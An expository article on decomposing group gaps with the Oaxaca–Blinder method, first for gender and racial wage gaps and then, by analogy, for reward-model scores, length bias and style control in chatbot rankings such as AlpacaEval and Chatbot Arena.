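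If men also have more work experience, which the data do not record, and the difference is worth 3 points, then only 1 of the 4 unexplained points reflects unequal pay for equal workers. This assumes that experience is unrelated to schooling within each group, so that leaving it out doesn't change the slopes. If women instead have an unrecorded advantage worth 2 points, such as better qualifications for the same number of years of schooling, the difference in treatment is 6 points, which is more than the 4 left unexplained.

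Errors in a recorded variable also change the unexplained part. If the schooling records contain random mistakes with a variance of 1, and true schooling has a variance of 4 within each group, the estimated slope shrinks to four-fifths of its true value. Men's slope falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the explained part falls from 4 to 3.2, and the unexplained part rises to 4.8. If women had more schooling than men, the same mistakes would understate women's advantage and make the unexplained part too small. Work experience is often badly measured because many surveys record only the years since a person left school, which overstates experience for anyone who has taken time out of work. Studies using this measure explain less of the gap than studies using actual experience.

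The workers in the data may also be unrepresentative. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* describes a case in which women expect employers to discriminate, and only the most able look for work. Employed women are then more able on average than employed men with the same schooling, so comparing their pay with men's understates the discrimination. The women who stayed at home because of discrimination do not appear in the wage data.

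The hardest choice is whether to control for characteristics that discrimination may have shaped. Suppose, for example, that a firm pays 30 in senior jobs and 20 in junior ones, regardless of sex, but promotes 60 percent of its men and only 20 percent of its equally qualified women. Men's pay then averages 26 and women's 22. Controlling for job level moves the whole gap of 4 from unexplained to explained, even though discrimination in promotion caused all of it.

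Leaving occupation out of the regression can be just as misleading. Men and women may choose different occupations for reasons unrelated to employers, and some occupations pay more to make up for risk or inconvenient hours. Blau and Kahn (2016) add in *The Gender Wage Gap* that women are on average more averse to risk, which may lead them to avoid occupations with variable earnings. A regression without occupation puts the resulting pay difference in the unexplained part.

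The unexplained part of a wage gap is not, in general, an upper bound on discrimination when the regression has few controls, or a lower bound when it has many. With few controls, it can still be too small, because women may have unrecorded advantages, or because they may have expected discrimination and been discouraged from gaining the experience that the regression controls for. Even with many controls, it can be too large if the regression omits something that affects productivity.

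Experiments provide more direct evidence of discrimination, because the researcher can make applicants identical on paper. Blau and Kahn describe a study by Correll, Benard and Paik, who sent employers applications from fictional candidates with equivalent qualifications. Employers called mothers back about half as often as women without children, while fathers were at no disadvantage. A later experiment on academic hiring found no penalty for mothers. Such studies can show that some employers discriminate, but a difference in callbacks can't be converted into percentage points of the national wage gap.

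### The US gap with short and long lists of controls

Blau and Kahn's estimates show how much the choice of controls matters. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families that records actual work experience, and limited their sample to full-time employees aged 25 to 64 outside farming. Their short list of controls contained education, experience, race and ethnicity, region, and whether the worker lived in a metropolitan area. The full list added industry, occupation, government employment and union coverage. They left out marriage and children because a woman's work and family decisions influence each other.

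Women's typical hourly pay rose from 62.1 percent of men's in 1980 to 79.3 percent in 2010. Using men's pay formula as the reference, Blau and Kahn found these unexplained parts, in log points and as shares of each year's gap:

| Controls | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | 0.341 (71%) | 0.197 (85%) |
| Full list | 0.231 (49%) | 0.088 (38%) |

For 2010, the adjusted pay ratio was 82.1 percent with the short list and 91.6 percent with the full list. Most of the difference came from occupation and industry, which together accounted for about half of the gap. Someone who regards occupation as a free choice will prefer the full list, someone who thinks employers keep women out of well-paid occupations will prefer the short one, and the regressions fit the data under either view.

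With the short list, the unexplained part of the gap fell by 0.144 log points, but its share of the gap rose from 71 to 85 percent. The share rose because the explained part shrank even faster, as women overtook men in education and nearly caught up in experience. A reader who saw only the percentages might think that women were being treated worse than before.

Labels in the explained part also need care. Between 1981 and 2011, men's lead in the share of workers who were managers fell from 12 percentage points to 2, and women also entered professions that men had dominated. Yet occupation's contribution to the gap rose from 0.051 to 0.076 log points, because pay had risen in occupations where women were still scarce. The label "occupation" therefore covers both changes in the jobs women held and changes in what each occupation paid.

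Pew Research Center put the gap in median hourly earnings at 15 cents on the dollar in 2024, without adjusting for workers' characteristics. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) gives a newer adjusted estimate, based on data from the same family survey for 1990 to 2019 and using people's whole careers instead of a few summaries of their experience.

### Learning a summary of a career

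Possible careers are too numerous for a regression to treat each one separately, so economists usually reduce a career to years of experience and current occupation. Vafa and colleagues instead used CAREER, a foundation model, which is trained on a large general dataset before being adapted to a particular task. CAREER had learned to predict people's next jobs by training on about 24 million résumés. It converts a career into a list of numbers, called a representation, which another part of the model can use to predict wages.

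A representation computed from a person's whole career can still leave out something important. Suppose managers come from either engineering or bookkeeping, and former engineers earn 40 and former bookkeepers 30, whatever their sex. If 80 percent of male managers and 20 percent of female managers are former engineers, men average 38 and women 32. Career history explains the entire gap of 6, but a representation that records only that a person is a manager leaves all of it unexplained.

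Vafa and colleagues derive a formula for this bias, which depends on the product of two errors, one in the wage predicted from the representation and the other in the predicted odds that a worker is a woman. With equal numbers of male and female managers, the predicted odds are 1. The predicted wage for the men is 38. Among former bookkeepers, the true odds are 4, so the predicted odds are 3 too low, while the men's predicted wage is 8 too high, giving a product of −24. For men who were engineers, the predicted wage is 2 too low and the predicted odds are 0.75 too high, giving −1.5. Weighted by the men's shares of 20 and 80 percent, the products average −6, which matches the size of the false gap. Losing the distinction between engineers and bookkeepers would cause no bias if both earned the same, or if men and women had the same mix of backgrounds.

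Researchers usually adapt a foundation model by training it further to predict the outcome, here wages, as accurately as possible. Vafa and colleagues show that this does not prevent the bias. A detail of someone's career may improve wage predictions so little that the model drops it, yet differ enough between men and women to change the unexplained part. Researchers also cannot calculate the bias directly, because they would need to know how wages depend on the full career, which is what the representation is meant to approximate.

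They tested three alternatives. One trained the representation to predict wages and sex together, and another alternated between the two tasks. The third, difference-based training, first used the career to predict wages and sex separately, then learned how the remaining differences in wages related to the remaining differences in sex. To compare the methods, they generated artificial wages and group labels for real careers, so they knew the true unexplained gap. All three alternatives estimated this gap better than ordinary training did. In the real data, the two that predict individual wages did so slightly less accurately than ordinary training, so predictive accuracy is a poor way to choose between methods.

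Their estimates of women's pay as a percentage of men's were:

| Adjustment | Pay ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Regression with summaries of the career | 88.6% |
| Full career, alternating training | 90.4% |
| Full career, joint training | 90.7% |
| Full career, difference-based training | 93.4% |

In log terms, the unexplained share of the gap falls from 47 percent with the regression to between 27 and 40 percent with full careers. This range is much wider than one would expect from the published standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points, because those are calculated with each trained model held fixed. Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based result, which did best on their validation measure. But it beat alternating training by less than the margin of error, so the evidence for its estimate of 93.4 percent over the 90.4 percent from alternating training is weak.

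The numbers in a representation have no names, so Vafa and colleagues had to work out afterwards what the regression had missed. They grouped similar careers and looked for the groups that best predicted wages. One group, managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians, was 83 percent male and earned more than other managers. The group's name describes its members' past jobs but doesn't explain their higher pay. Vafa and colleagues suggest that these people may have different skills, or may hold engineering-management jobs that the survey's occupation codes do not distinguish.

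A fuller career history can also move more of the effect of past discrimination into the explained part. If an employer refused to hire a woman as an engineer twenty years ago, her record now shows a different career, and the model treats the resulting pay difference as explained. The smaller unexplained part is therefore not evidence that discrimination is less common than Blau and Kahn's figures implied. *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, a related talk by Vafa, Blei and Athey, calls such decompositions descriptive and says its aim is not to measure discrimination.

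### When a split supports a causal claim

Fortin and colleagues give three conditions for the unexplained part to reflect only the difference between two pay formulas. First, moving one group onto the other's formula must leave that formula unchanged, unlike in the earlier example of abolishing unions. Second, each kind of worker must exist in both groups, which is a problem when comparing pay in 1980 and 2000 because some computing jobs of 2000 did not exist in 1980. Third, workers with the same measured characteristics must have the same mix of unmeasured ones in both groups, which economists call ignorability.

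Ignorability can hold even when the data omit something that affects pay, such as ability. If more able people get more schooling, the part of the gap that a regression attributes to schooling will include some of the effect of ability. The total explained and unexplained parts are still valid as long as ability and schooling are related in the same way among men and women. A causal claim about one characteristic therefore needs stronger assumptions than a claim about the totals.

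Even when these conditions hold, Fortin and colleagues are reluctant to call the unexplained part the causal effect of being a woman. Researchers cannot assign a worker's sex as they might assign a drug. Sex also affects education, occupation and experience, so holding them constant leaves out some of its effect on pay. The unexplained part would then capture, at most, the effect of sex that does not pass through the measured characteristics.

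Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, avoid this difficulty by asking about changes to something other than group membership. Using a survey that had followed American men since 1979, they compared the wages of Black and white men in their early forties. The initial gap in log wages was −0.41. They then estimated how much of the gap would remain if an intervention gave Black men the same distribution of test scores in youth as white men, the same childhood circumstances (measured by the mother's schooling, household income and poverty), or both.

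| What the intervention equalizes | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among people with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The 65 percent figure is the reduction in the gap between men who had similar childhoods. A programme with this effect would raise poor Black children's scores only to those of poor white children, leaving the effects of unequal childhoods in place. The 66 percent figure is the reduction in the whole gap. To calculate it, Jackson and VanderWeele add the 0.19 reduction among people with similar childhoods to the roughly 0.08 of the 0.11 childhood effect that operates through test scores. The remaining gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the estimate is imprecise.

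An Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition can produce each of these estimates, but only under conditions that researchers do not check in most applications. The first is that the analysis must adjust for all confounders, meaning everything that affects both the target of the intervention and wages. Childhood poverty, for example, can lower test scores and also lower wages in other ways, so a regression that omitted it would attribute some of poverty's effect to test scores. The second is that neither race nor an earlier target affects the confounders of a later target. This condition would fail if schools placed Black students in less demanding courses and those courses affected both their test scores and their later wages. Jackson and VanderWeele provide other formulas for such cases, but these formulas still require data on the confounders. They acknowledge that their own measures of childhood leave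 out parents' occupations, among other things.

The results also depend on how education is measured. With childhood circumstances left as they were, the wage gap fell by 66 percent when Jackson and VanderWeele equalized test scores, but by 27 percent when they equalized total years of schooling. They suggest this may be because Black and white men differed more in test scores than in years of schooling.

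## The wage-gap method applied to reward scores

An analyst could apply the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to reward scores without changing the algebra. Responses would replace workers, scores would replace wages, and attributes such as length and accuracy would replace schooling and experience. The two groups might be responses from an earlier and a later version of a language model, called policies in reinforcement learning. The unexplained part would mean something different, because a reward model scores all responses by one rule, while two groups of workers may be paid by different formulas. Nobody appears to have published an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of reward-model scores, so this use of the method is an argument by analogy.

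### One rule for both groups

Let f be the reward model's rule for turning a prompt and a response into a score. The gap between the average scores of groups A and B is

gap = (average of f over A's texts) − (average of f over B's texts)

Both terms use the same f, so the gap can come only from the texts. If a list of attributes described the prompts and responses completely, the explained part would be the whole gap.

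Real lists of attributes are incomplete, so a residual can still appear. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per 100 words and 2 points for a correct answer. Two policies both write 200 words on average, but one is correct 50 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, so their average scores are 3.0 and 3.6. If the analyst records only length, and length is unrelated to correctness within each policy's responses, the whole gap of 0.6 is unexplained. A labour economist who found such a residual between men and women would have to consider discrimination. Discrimination can't explain the residual here, because the reward model receives only the text. Even if it has learned to score one policy's phrasing higher, that phrasing is an attribute of the text that the analyst left out.

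A missing attribute can also give the two groups different slopes. If the reward model favors correct responses, and longer responses are more often correct in only one group, a regression on length that omits correctness will show a higher return to length in that group. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's reliance on a set of attributes as the weights in the best linear approximation to its scores, and notes that these weights depend on the chosen attributes and the collection of texts as well as on the model. A difference in slopes is therefore not evidence that the model scores the two groups by different rules.

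### A bend in the reward for length

A residual can also appear when the regression includes every relevant attribute but has the wrong shape. Suppose a reward model scores responses based only on length, giving 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and 0.2 points per 100 words after that. Responses from an earlier policy are spread evenly from 100 to 300 words, and those from a later policy from 300 to 500. The average lengths are 200 and 400 words and the average rewards are 2 and 3.2, so the gap is 1.2.

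The relationship within each group is perfectly linear, so fitting a line to each group will not reveal a problem.

| Slope used, per 100 words | Explained by length | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier responses' slope (1.0) | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Later responses' slope (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Midpoint (0.6) | 1.2 | 0 |

The residual changes sign when the reference group changes, even though length is the only cause of the gap. This happens because the two lines cross at 300 words, which is between the groups' averages, as in the earlier blood-pressure example.

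The midpoint gives the right answer only because the example is symmetrical. If the later responses were spread evenly from 300 to 700 words, they would average 500 words and 3.4 points. The gap would then be 1.4 points, but the midpoint slope would attribute 1.8 points to length, leaving a residual of −0.4.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar bend in a real reward model. They trained a small network to track the reward using only the length of each response. The fitted curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then flattened, and in some cases declined slightly. The curve shows an association, so part of the early rise may reflect better content in the longer responses.

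In the invented example, the two groups also have almost no lengths in common, so each group's line has to predict scores for lengths outside its own data. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) identifies such extrapolation as a source of bias in wage studies when some women have no comparable men in the data and the wage equation has the wrong form.

A more flexible model would not solve the problem. Models built from decision trees give flat predictions beyond the range of their data. One fitted to the earlier responses would predict about 3 points for anything over 300 words, and one fitted to the later responses would predict about 3 points for anything under 300. With the earlier group as the reference, 1.0 points of the gap would be explained and 0.2 unexplained, and using the later group would reverse these figures.

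The analyst has two remedies that a labour economist lacks. One is to generate some 400-word responses with the earlier policy and score them, to see directly how the reward behaves at that length. The other is to fit one formula to both groups. Pooling can hide unequal treatment in wages, as the flat bonus for men showed, but the analyst already knows that a single reward model applies the same rule to both groups. A pooled formula with a bend at 300 words explains the whole gap of 1.2. It would still attribute too much of the gap to length if the later responses were also more accurate and the analyst had not recorded accuracy.

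### When there really are two rules

Comparing two reward models, or two versions of one, involves a second rule. In a simple case, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a public reward model's scores, then repeated the training with a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The two rules differ only by the penalty, so the effect of changing the rule is easy to calculate. The strongest penalty lowers the average score by 16.3 points on responses averaging 204 tokens and by 13.6 on those averaging 170.

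The closest published work to an Oaxaca–Blinder split of reward scores is a study of school essays. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) studied persuasive essays by American students, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on average. Kunievsky and Pertusi trained one model to predict the better-off students' scores and another to predict the poorer students' scores. To measure content, they had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its argument, and used the gap that remained between the two groups' rewritten essays. They estimated that content accounted for 69 percent of the original gap, style for 26 percent and the difference between the two scoring models for 5 percent.

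If one reward model had graded all the essays, the last component would have been zero. But both scoring models approximate human judgements, so the 5 percent may reflect different grading standards or something about the essays that the models' inputs left out. For example, the numerical summary of each essay's content covered only the first 512 tokens.

### Koh's decomposition

*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) describes a method that works with any scoring rule, linear or not. It treats the gap in average outcome between groups A and B as the result of a series of switches. One switch replaces B's rule with A's, and each of the others replaces one of B's attributes with A's. Turning on all the switches changes the average outcome from B's to A's.

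The effect of a switch can depend on which others are already on, so Koh uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for factors that come in bundles. The rule switch is one bundle and the attribute switches are the other. The first stage turns on each bundle as a whole and averages its effect over the two orders. Koh calls the rule's share the structure effect and the attributes' share the composition effect. They correspond to the unexplained and explained parts of a wage gap, and with linear rules they equal the parts computed with the midpoint reference.

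Suppose a company reports that its reward model's average margin between preferred and rejected responses rose from 2.0 last year to 3.5 this year. Between the two measurements, it replaced both the reward model and the set of test pairs. Scoring each set with each model gives four averages.

| | Last year's pairs | This year's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| New reward model | 2.5 | 3.5 |

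Replacing the model first adds 0.5, and replacing the pairs then adds 1.0. In the other order, the pairs add 1.2 and the model adds 0.3. Taking the mean across the two orders gives a structure effect of 0.4 for the model and a composition effect of 1.1 for the pairs. Publishing the averages for all four combinations of model and pairs would let readers see how much the two orders differ.

In wage studies, economists have to estimate two of the four averages because they are counterfactual. The company can calculate all four by running its models on the full texts. The comparison then includes everything in the texts, and the structure effect measures only the difference between the models on these pairs.

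Koh's own application shows how much harder this is with observational data. In a study of gut bacteria, British men had an average body mass index 0.53 lower than that of American men. Koh used the abundance of 53 groups of bacteria as the attributes and assigned 81 percent of the gap to structure. But the structure effect also includes differences in age, diet and exercise, which were not among the attributes, and Koh calls the results descriptive, not causal.

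The company example uses margins because average scores would make the structure effect arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of the new model's scores would not change any preference, but would add 10 to a structure effect calculated from scores. The two models' margins must also be on the same scale, and those of Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, for example, are not. Doubling the new model's margins would leave all its rankings unchanged but raise the structure effect from 0.4 to 3.4. The company could divide each model's margins by their typical size on a fixed set of pairs, but the result would depend on the set it chose.

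### Switching one attribute at a time

The second stage of Koh's method divides the composition effect among the attributes. It turns on the attribute switches one by one, averages the results over every order, and averages again over the two rules. When only some switches are on, the calculation needs hybrids, such as a response with the length of a later response and the correctness of an earlier one. The analyst has to decide which later response supplies the length for each earlier one.

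The first invented reward model, in which length and correctness interact, shows why this matters. It gives 0 to a short, wrong response, 1 to a long, wrong one, 2 to a short, correct one and 6 to a long, correct one. Half of the earlier responses are short and wrong, and half are long and correct, so they average 3. The later responses are all long and, as before, half are correct, so they average 3.5.

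| Pairing | Length | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with wrong, correct with correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At random | 0.875 | −0.375 | 0.5 |

Under random pairing, switching correctness first produces all four combinations in equal numbers. Their average score is 2.25, so correctness appears to lower the score by 0.75. Switching correctness after length has no effect, so averaging the two orders gives correctness a contribution of −0.375. This contribution is negative only because random pairing broke the link between length and correctness in the earlier responses.

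Koh recommends pairing members of the two groups to be as similar as possible, measured by the squared differences between their attributes on a common scale. If the groups are identical, this pairs each member with an identical one, so switching an attribute changes nothing. With random pairing, switching an attribute can change the score even though the groups are the same. The choice of pairing doesn't affect the total structure and composition effects, only the division among attributes. If the attributes' contributions to the score simply add up, it doesn't affect that division either.

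Pairing responses by prompt, an obvious alternative, also fails Koh's test, because two responses sampled from the same policy usually differ. Hybrids built from two identical policies could therefore have a different average score from the originals.

The second stage is also harder to use with reward models, because a reward model scores texts and a hybrid is only a list of attribute values. The analyst must either produce a text with those values or train another model to predict scores from attributes, and that second model can miss attributes just as a wage regression can. Some hybrids may also have no plausible text, such as a 40-word response with six worked examples. In Koh's work on gut bacteria, hybrids similarly broke the mathematical constraint on the measurements, so Koh replaced each one with the nearest valid point.

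Koh's method does not divide the structure effect among attributes. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a division can go wrong even when both groups share one rule. Functional ANOVA, one of the methods examined, splits a rule into a constant, a term for each attribute and terms for interactions, and centres each term on the average of the group being analysed.

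Their simplest case also applies to a reward of 1 point per 100 words. With length in hundreds of words, the method writes this rule as 2 + (length − 2) for responses averaging 200 words and as 4 + (length − 4) for responses averaging 400 words. When both versions are applied to the shorter responses, the second has a constant 2 points higher and a length term 2 points lower. These differences add up to zero because the rule is the same, but a report that listed them separately would wrongly describe a change in how the model rewards length. Changing the zero point for schooling caused the same problem in the wage example.

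Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues prove that, for attributes with discrete values and under some smoothness conditions, a method is guaranteed to avoid this error only if its terms do not depend on the groups' data. One could centre the terms on a fixed, artificial mix of texts, but that mix may include combinations of attributes that no policy produces, and a fitted model's predictions are unreliable for those combinations.

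### Group averages and single pairs

Comparing average scores is safest when both policies answer the same prompts. Each prompt's arbitrary zero level then cancels, and the gap between the averages equals the average margin. With different prompts, the zero levels remain in the gap. They also affect regression slopes, as Lamparth and colleagues note, unless the analyst first subtracts each prompt's average score.

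*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, reports a difference in average reward of about 0.17 across 1,148 paired groups and 0.14 in an unpaired comparison. The two comparisons also used different rules for including responses, so the discrepancy cannot be attributed to task difficulty alone. Structured output and workplace assistance tasks accounted for 95 percent of the paired difference. That share depends on each task's reward scale, so the study treats the differences within each task as more informative.

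Even a correct account of an average margin may not fit any one pair. In the example with the bend, suppose each later response answers the same prompt as an earlier one and is exactly 200 words longer. The average margin is 1.2 points, and length explains all of it. But going from 100 to 300 words adds 2.0 points, while going from 300 to 500 adds only 0.4. Using the group result to explain one of these pairs could give an error of 0.8 points, even though the group result has no residual.

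Two responses are also too few to estimate a slope, so a regression-based account of one pair must use slopes estimated from a larger collection. The regression's errors for individual responses cancel out in a comparison of averages, but they remain in a single pair and can be large. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested how well a text's language and its improbability under a language model predict reward-model scores. In one reward model built on Qwen2-7B, the two variables together explained 24.6 percent of the variance in scores on reasoning tasks and 4.7 percent on chat. These percentages describe variation in scores, not a gap between two groups. An Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition based on equally weak regressions would still add up exactly to the gap in averages, while leaving most of the variation between individual responses unexplained.

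## Separating length, style and prompt-independent reward from the rest

Some methods split a preference into a part that researchers consider superficial, such as the effect of length, and a remainder that they call quality or substance. These methods measure only the superficial part, so the remainder can include any aspect of style that nobody measured. The superficial part can also include some quality, because longer answers often contain more correct content.

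### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval automatically ranks chatbots on their answers to 805 instructions. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with a baseline model's and gives the probability that the chatbot's is better. The average probability is the chatbot's win rate. The judge favours long answers, which makes the ranking easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this by testing GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers, which were the baseline. Its win rate was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

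To correct for length, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

log odds of preferring the chatbot = model term + length term + instruction term

The log odds correspond to a reward model's margin. The model term is a constant for each chatbot, measured against the baseline. The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences and φ is the chatbot's length coefficient. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline, and the size of this adjustment varies between chatbots.

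Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms and convert the result back into an average probability. This length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the chatbot if its answers were as long as the baseline's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate then varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent between the concise and detailed versions. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and gained 20 places. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase has a p-value of 0.07, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

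### Why equal length is a choice

Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. It also sets a reference length, and because each chatbot has its own length coefficient, choosing a different reference can change the ranking. Suppose chatbot A has a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 1.0, while B has a model term of 0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.2. Leaving the instruction term aside, B leads by 0.4 to 0.2 at equal length. If both chatbots' answers are longer than the baseline's by enough for the tanh function to reach 0.5, A leads by 0.7 to 0.5. The two chatbots' lines cross, as the groups' lines did in the blood-pressure example.

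*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length. In its tests, one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the answer length requested. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can include more useful material.

The regression can also attribute losses to length when the answers are poor. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full set had an ordinary win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9 percent, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A mild penalty on large length coefficients lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent.

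### Style control in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous chatbots and asks them to vote. LMSYS, the group behind it, ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style features to that model:

log odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a chatbot's score after controlling for style. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, then puts the features on a common scale. Before this rescaling, the length difference is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

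The γ coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient on lists by almost three-quarters, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Controlling for length also moved one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 10th place to 8th, while controlling for formatting moved it to 13th and controlling for both left it 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length control, 8th with the formatting control and 10th with both. The ranking by "substance" that an analyst gets from the same votes therefore depends on what they count as style.

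In a follow-up, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which a language model classified from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Before this change, any votes that a chatbot won by being cheerful had been credited to its substance. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time, which is not a property of the answer.

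LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. When a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step, for example, the answer may become both longer and better, and some of the improvement is then attributed to length in the regression.

### A reward model with a separate length score

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the separation into the reward model itself. The model has two final layers, called heads, which take the same hidden state as input and produce a quality score and a length score. The sum of the two scores is trained to predict people's choices, as in an ordinary reward model. Extra penalties push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another penalty pushes the two heads' weights towards right angles, so that they use different directions in the hidden state. After training, developers discard the length head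 and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 22,065 comparisons. The rank correlation between its scores and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on new comparisons was slightly lower, at 69.2 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

| Test pairs | Ordinary model | Quality score |
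|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality score still favoured the longer response about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model. A correlation near zero therefore did not make the score neutral between long and short responses to the same prompt. One likely reason is that the training formula calculates the correlation separately for the preferred and the rejected responses in each batch. It therefore mostly compares responses to different prompts, even though the zero level of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and does not directly compare the two responses in a pair.

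In a study of eight college students, participants preferred answers from chatbots trained with the quality score to answers of similar average length from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

### When removing length removes quality

Perfect decorrelation would cause a different problem, because the length score could include some of the reward for correctness. Suppose that a reward model gives 1 point for a long response and 2 points for a correct one, with no interaction. Half of the responses are long, and 80 percent of the long responses are correct, against 20 percent of the short ones. Correctness adds an average of 1.6 points to long responses and 0.4 to short ones. A quality score that is uncorrelated with length must have the same average for both groups, so the length score has to include the 1.2-point difference.

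| Response | Reward | Length score | "Quality" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Long, wrong | 1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Long, correct | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The last column averages 0.4 for both long and short responses, so it passes the correlation test. But it gives a short, correct response 1.2 points more than an equally correct long one. People's choices can't reveal the mistake, because the two scores still add up to the right reward. *ODIN*'s other penalties may prevent this exact solution, but they don't measure correctness either. A researcher could look for the problem by rewriting responses to change only their length.

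*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, from 2026, acknowledges that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which are longer. It criticises earlier methods for handling only one bias or only linear correlations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also from 2026, splits the hidden state into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length or flattery. It then trains the second set to carry as little information about the reward as possible. But if correct answers really are longer, their length carries information about their quality.

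### Altering the neurons that track style

CIRM, a method from April 2026, changes a finished reward model without retraining it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure five attributes of each response:

- its length in characters
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the share of its words that also appear in the prompt
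- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of markers for bold text

They then measure how strongly the activity of each neuron, a single unit in the network, correlates with each attribute across 500 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. For each attribute, they select the neurons with the highest and lowest rank correlations. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces these neurons' outputs with their median values. Both responses in a pair then have the same values at these neurons, and Shinoda and colleagues call the remaining margin a controlled direct effect.

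In their example, the reward model FsfairX gave a well-formatted but false explanation of why leaves change colour a score of −3.0312, and a plain, correct one −3.0468. After the intervention, the false explanation scored −3.1250 and the correct one scored higher, at −3.0625. The altered neurons had contributed about 0.078 points in favour of the false explanation, five times the original margin of 0.016.

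The overall results are mixed. RM-Bench, another test, has easy pairs, in which the better response is also more stylish, and hard pairs, in which it is plainer. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a fixed length penalty and with a regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

| FsfairX with | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
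| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the losses on easy pairs that the length corrections cause. But it also did not improve FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs. It altered only 1,900 of that model's neurons, less than 0.1 percent. In GRM, a smaller reward model, it altered 21,500 neurons and raised accuracy on hard pairs from 45.7 to 47.6 percent, while lowering it on easy pairs by half a point. On RewardBench, CIRM made both models less accurate on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, the opposite of its intended effect.

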